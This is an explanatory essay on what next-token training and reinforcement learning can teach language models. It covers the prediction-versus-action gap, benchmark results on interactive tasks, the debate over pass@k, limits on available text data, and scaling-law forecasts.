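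Predictors can therefore surpass the individual people they learn from, mainly by averaging out those people's errors. Chess programs have gone much further by playing against themselves, which gives them evidence not found in any human record.

### Why is predicting not the same as acting?

A model trained on records of experts can predict what an expert would do next and still fail when it acts on its own predictions, as Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The records come from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so the model learns to predict a prize with probability 1 in whichever box the expert opens. When the model has to choose for itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. But it then treats its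 choice as if the expert had made it, and again predicts a prize with probability 1, when the correct probability is 1/2.

The error can persist even when the evidence goes against it. Suppose two illnesses are equally common, and drug A is the right drug for illness 1 and drug B for illness 2. Every day, a doctor uses test results that are missing from the records to choose each patient's drug. The doctor gives drug A to 90% of patients with illness 1 and 10% of patients with illness 2, and drug B to the rest. A patient has a 60% chance of improving that day on the right drug and a 40% chance on the wrong one. A model is trained on these records, which show only the drugs and the outcomes.

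| What has happened | Probability of illness 1 if a doctor chose the drug | If the model chose it without test results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Drug A given | 90% | 50% |
| No improvement | 86% | 40% |
| Drug A again, still no improvement | 97% | 31% |

When a doctor prescribes drug A twice, the prescriptions are good evidence of illness 1 because the doctor has seen the tests, but the model's own prescriptions are not evidence of which illness the patient has. If the model treats them as a doctor's, it will assign illness 1 a probability of 97% after drug A fails twice, and it will choose drug A again with a probability of 88%. If it assigned illness 1 the correct probability of 31%, it would choose drug A with a probability of 35%.

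In the Bayesian mixture that an ideal predictor matches, each hypothesis θ gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted both the action a and the outcome o:

new weight ∝ old weight × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

For the model's own actions, the correct rule leaves out the middle factor:

new weight ∝ old weight × P(o | θ, a)

Next-token training on other people's records teaches only the first rule. Ortega and colleagues show that the two rules agree when the model sees everything the expert saw. They also show that ordinary supervised training can teach a network the second rule, but only if the training data includes corrections to the network's own actions as well as recordings of an expert.

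A related worry is that small errors build up. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post attributes this argument to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Each token a model writes may take it a little further from the human text it trained on, and it continues as if its mistakes were correct. If every step has a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. But this assumes that the model never corrects an error. People also make mistakes in long tasks.

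### From knowing to doing

In late 2024, language models were still poor at acting even in simple settings. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) tested eight leading models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on six tasks. The prompts contained up to 512 complete expert demonstrations and were up to a million tokens long.

The best models nearly solved simple crosswords and played noughts and crosses about as well as possible. Most found their way across an empty grid. But at chess, all of them lost most of their games to the weakest version of Stockfish, even when the prompt listed the legal moves. None did better than random button-pressing at an Atari shooting game, because they tended to repeat actions, and holding down the fire button produces only one shot. More demonstrations usually made little difference and sometimes made performance worse.

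Ruoss and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap, because the same models could explain chess in detail when asked. The main cause can't be that the models drew false conclusions from their own actions, because the researchers mostly chose tasks in which the model could see everything relevant, partly to avoid that problem. Nearly all the models could copy a demonstration when they faced the same game again, so they could at least find and repeat actions in the prompt. But they couldn't reliably apply those actions to a new game.

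In early 2026, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* still described models' performance on interactive tasks as brittle. The results on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without instructions, have overtaken that description. Faisal reports these scores from December 2026:

| Model | Standard software | Software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|
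| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Performance still depends heavily on the surrounding software, so some brittleness remains. But the best models can now learn an unfamiliar game by playing it, which is a harder test of acting than most LMAct tasks. Their developers achieved this with reinforcement learning as well as next-token training.

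### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Systems trained with both next-token prediction and reinforcement learning are clearly not limited to what people have already written. Faisal mentions two mathematical results from 2026: OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. To judge what next-token training contributed to such results, we need to know whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes a base model's existing ones more reliable.

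Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it mostly does the latter. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer to a mathematics or coding problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

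1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A single attempt would probably fail, making the model look incapable even though it can find the answer.

The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts than the version trained by reinforcement learning did. These weren't mostly lucky guesses, since the researchers read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems in one set and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems.

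Such a reversal can happen if training strengthens some solutions at the expense of others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Training raises this to 90% on one problem and lowers it to 0.01% on the other. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to about 51%.

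Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in their base models. That conclusion depends on how rare a solution can be before we say that a model lacks the ability to find it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that standard reinforcement learning can't produce an output that starts with zero probability, but this rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every text some probability. A correct proof with a probability of 2^−1000 is "already present" only in the sense that random typing could also produce it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and their argument relies on base models succeeding within a realistic number of attempts.

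Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that a model learned nothing new. In a typical setup, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If it succeeds once, its success rate is probably high enough that at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. In their experiment, continuing from the 5th to the 20th pass through the training problems raised the single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

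They also found that after ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of the gains could be luck, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Their other experiment provides stronger evidence. Training the model only on problems for which all eight attempts had failed raised its pass@256 on hard benchmarks above the base model's.

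In November 2026, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. Training on the common digits reduced the range of images the networks could handle. Training on the rare ones widened it at first, but the networks gradually forgot the common ones. Language models showed the same trade-off between hard and easy problems. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed. On unfamiliar tasks a model has little to forget, so new abilities show up in the total. In mathematics, where base models are already strong, forgetting can hide them.

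Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills in new ways. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two ordinary problems, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights got 69% right, compared with 40% after training on ordinary problems, and one with 30 billion got 78% instead of 58%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on, and to build expressions with unfamiliar structures. But higher accuracy on longer problems could also come from more reliable individual steps, so these results don't settle the dispute.

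Studies of the networks' internals also reach different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features related to reasoning that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and clearly active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that the training changed a model's outputs without reshaping how it represented errors in arithmetic reasoning. They examined different things, so both could be right.

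Reinforcement learning seems able to add abilities, but in the usual setup much of its effect is to make existing ones more reliable. The detailed experiments here used models with at most 32 billion weights and far less training than leading companies can afford, so reinforcement learning may add more to the largest models than these experiments show. Greater reliability can also matter a great deal. An agent that completes each of 20 steps 80% of the time finishes the whole task about 1% of the time, but at 99% per step it finishes about 82% of the time.

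Yue and colleagues also found that a model can gain new abilities through next-token training on solutions written by a stronger model. A company could use reinforcement learning to discover solutions that no person has written, and then teach them to other models through next-token training. The capabilities that next-token training can deliver therefore depend on what people and machines have written.

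### Is the text running out?

Sutskever's compression argument gives the strongest reason to expect general abilities from raw text, but he also gave the best-known warning about the limits of training on it. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. (Pretraining is the large-scale next-token training that produces a base model.) He compared data to fossil fuel, and suggested agents, artificially generated data and more computation when the model answers as possible ways forward.

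In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Llama 3 had already used 15 trillion. We can estimate how much the rest would help from a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to the losses of over 400 language models:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

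Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the loss is in natural-log units per token. The last term is the penalty for limited data. Going from 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion lowers it from 0.084 to 0.036, a reduction of about 0.07 bits per token. A corrected fit that Epoch AI published in 2024 gives a reduction of only 0.03 bits. Both estimates extend the formula far beyond the data used to fit it. Still, they suggest that extra text has already produced most of the reduction in average loss that it can, at least with methods like those of 2022.

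Models may still have much ability to gain. A valuable kind of inference may save only 0.0005 bits per token, as in the earlier example, so even 0.03 bits leaves room for many such skills. Models can also learn more from the same text with better training methods, and developers can reuse text or select it more carefully. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited improvements in pretraining and later training, and said there were "no walls in sight". The leading companies rarely publish their models' losses or say how much each stage of training contributed, so outsiders can't easily check how far such gains continued in 2026.

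In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that same month, Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to an age of research. Sutskever thought the main problem was that models generalize much worse than people. This seems to conflict with the 2023 argument that larger networks come closer to an ideal compressor. Both can be true only if real networks are still far from that ideal, or if people start with useful knowledge that the networks have to learn.

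Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a more basic objection in an interview with Patel in September 2025. He argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and that it has no goal that would make one action better than another. He therefore regarded language models as a dead end and wanted agents that learn continually from their own experience.

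Yudkowsky's examples partly answer the first point, because text also contains the results of experiments and events. But it contains only what people chose to write down, and almost never what would have happened if the model itself had acted. Ortega and colleagues' analysis supports Sutton on this point. The agents of late 2026 are evidence against the stronger claim that language models lead nowhere, since reinforcement learning has turned networks that began as text predictors into capable players of unfamiliar games. These agents also support Sutton's view that experience matters, though they don't show that an agent could do as well without learning from text first.

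### What should a forecaster expect?

The compression view gives good reason to expect broad improvement as models predict varied text better, because an ideal compressor learns any skill that saves more bits than it takes to describe. Common skills save more bits than equally difficult rare ones, so we should expect them to improve first. The mathematics sets no ceiling at the human level, and we should expect models to exceed individual people on tasks that reward wide knowledge or averaging out errors.

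We have much less reason to expect next-token training to deliver skills that leave few traces in text, such as handling unfamiliar materials or running an organization whose records are private. No predictor can extract information that its data don't contain. Good prediction also doesn't supply goals or plans, which Hutter had to add to Solomonoff induction to get AIXI. Developers can supply these through reinforcement learning, but we can't use a falling log loss on text to predict how quickly that will work.

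Even when we can forecast the loss well, we can't predict from it which skills will appear. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, doubling the training text from 15 to 30 trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.02 bits per token. That reduction could come from about forty new skills that each lower the loss by 0.0005 bits, or entirely from learning more names and set phrases. The timing is equally uncertain, because a model may learn a rare skill long after the average loss has almost levelled off, and some skills become useful only when the model is reliable enough to combine many steps.

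The computing needed to improve a model is easier to estimate, but only when improvement means lower loss. To halve both of the formula's penalties, a developer needs about 8 times as many weights and 12 times as much text, which takes roughly 90 times as much computing, or about 50 times under the corrected fit. We can't infer from either figure how much computing a particular ability requires. A better training method or a few thousand well-chosen problems might produce the ability with far less, and if the text contains no trace of it, a larger model trained on the same text won't acquire it, however much computing is used.
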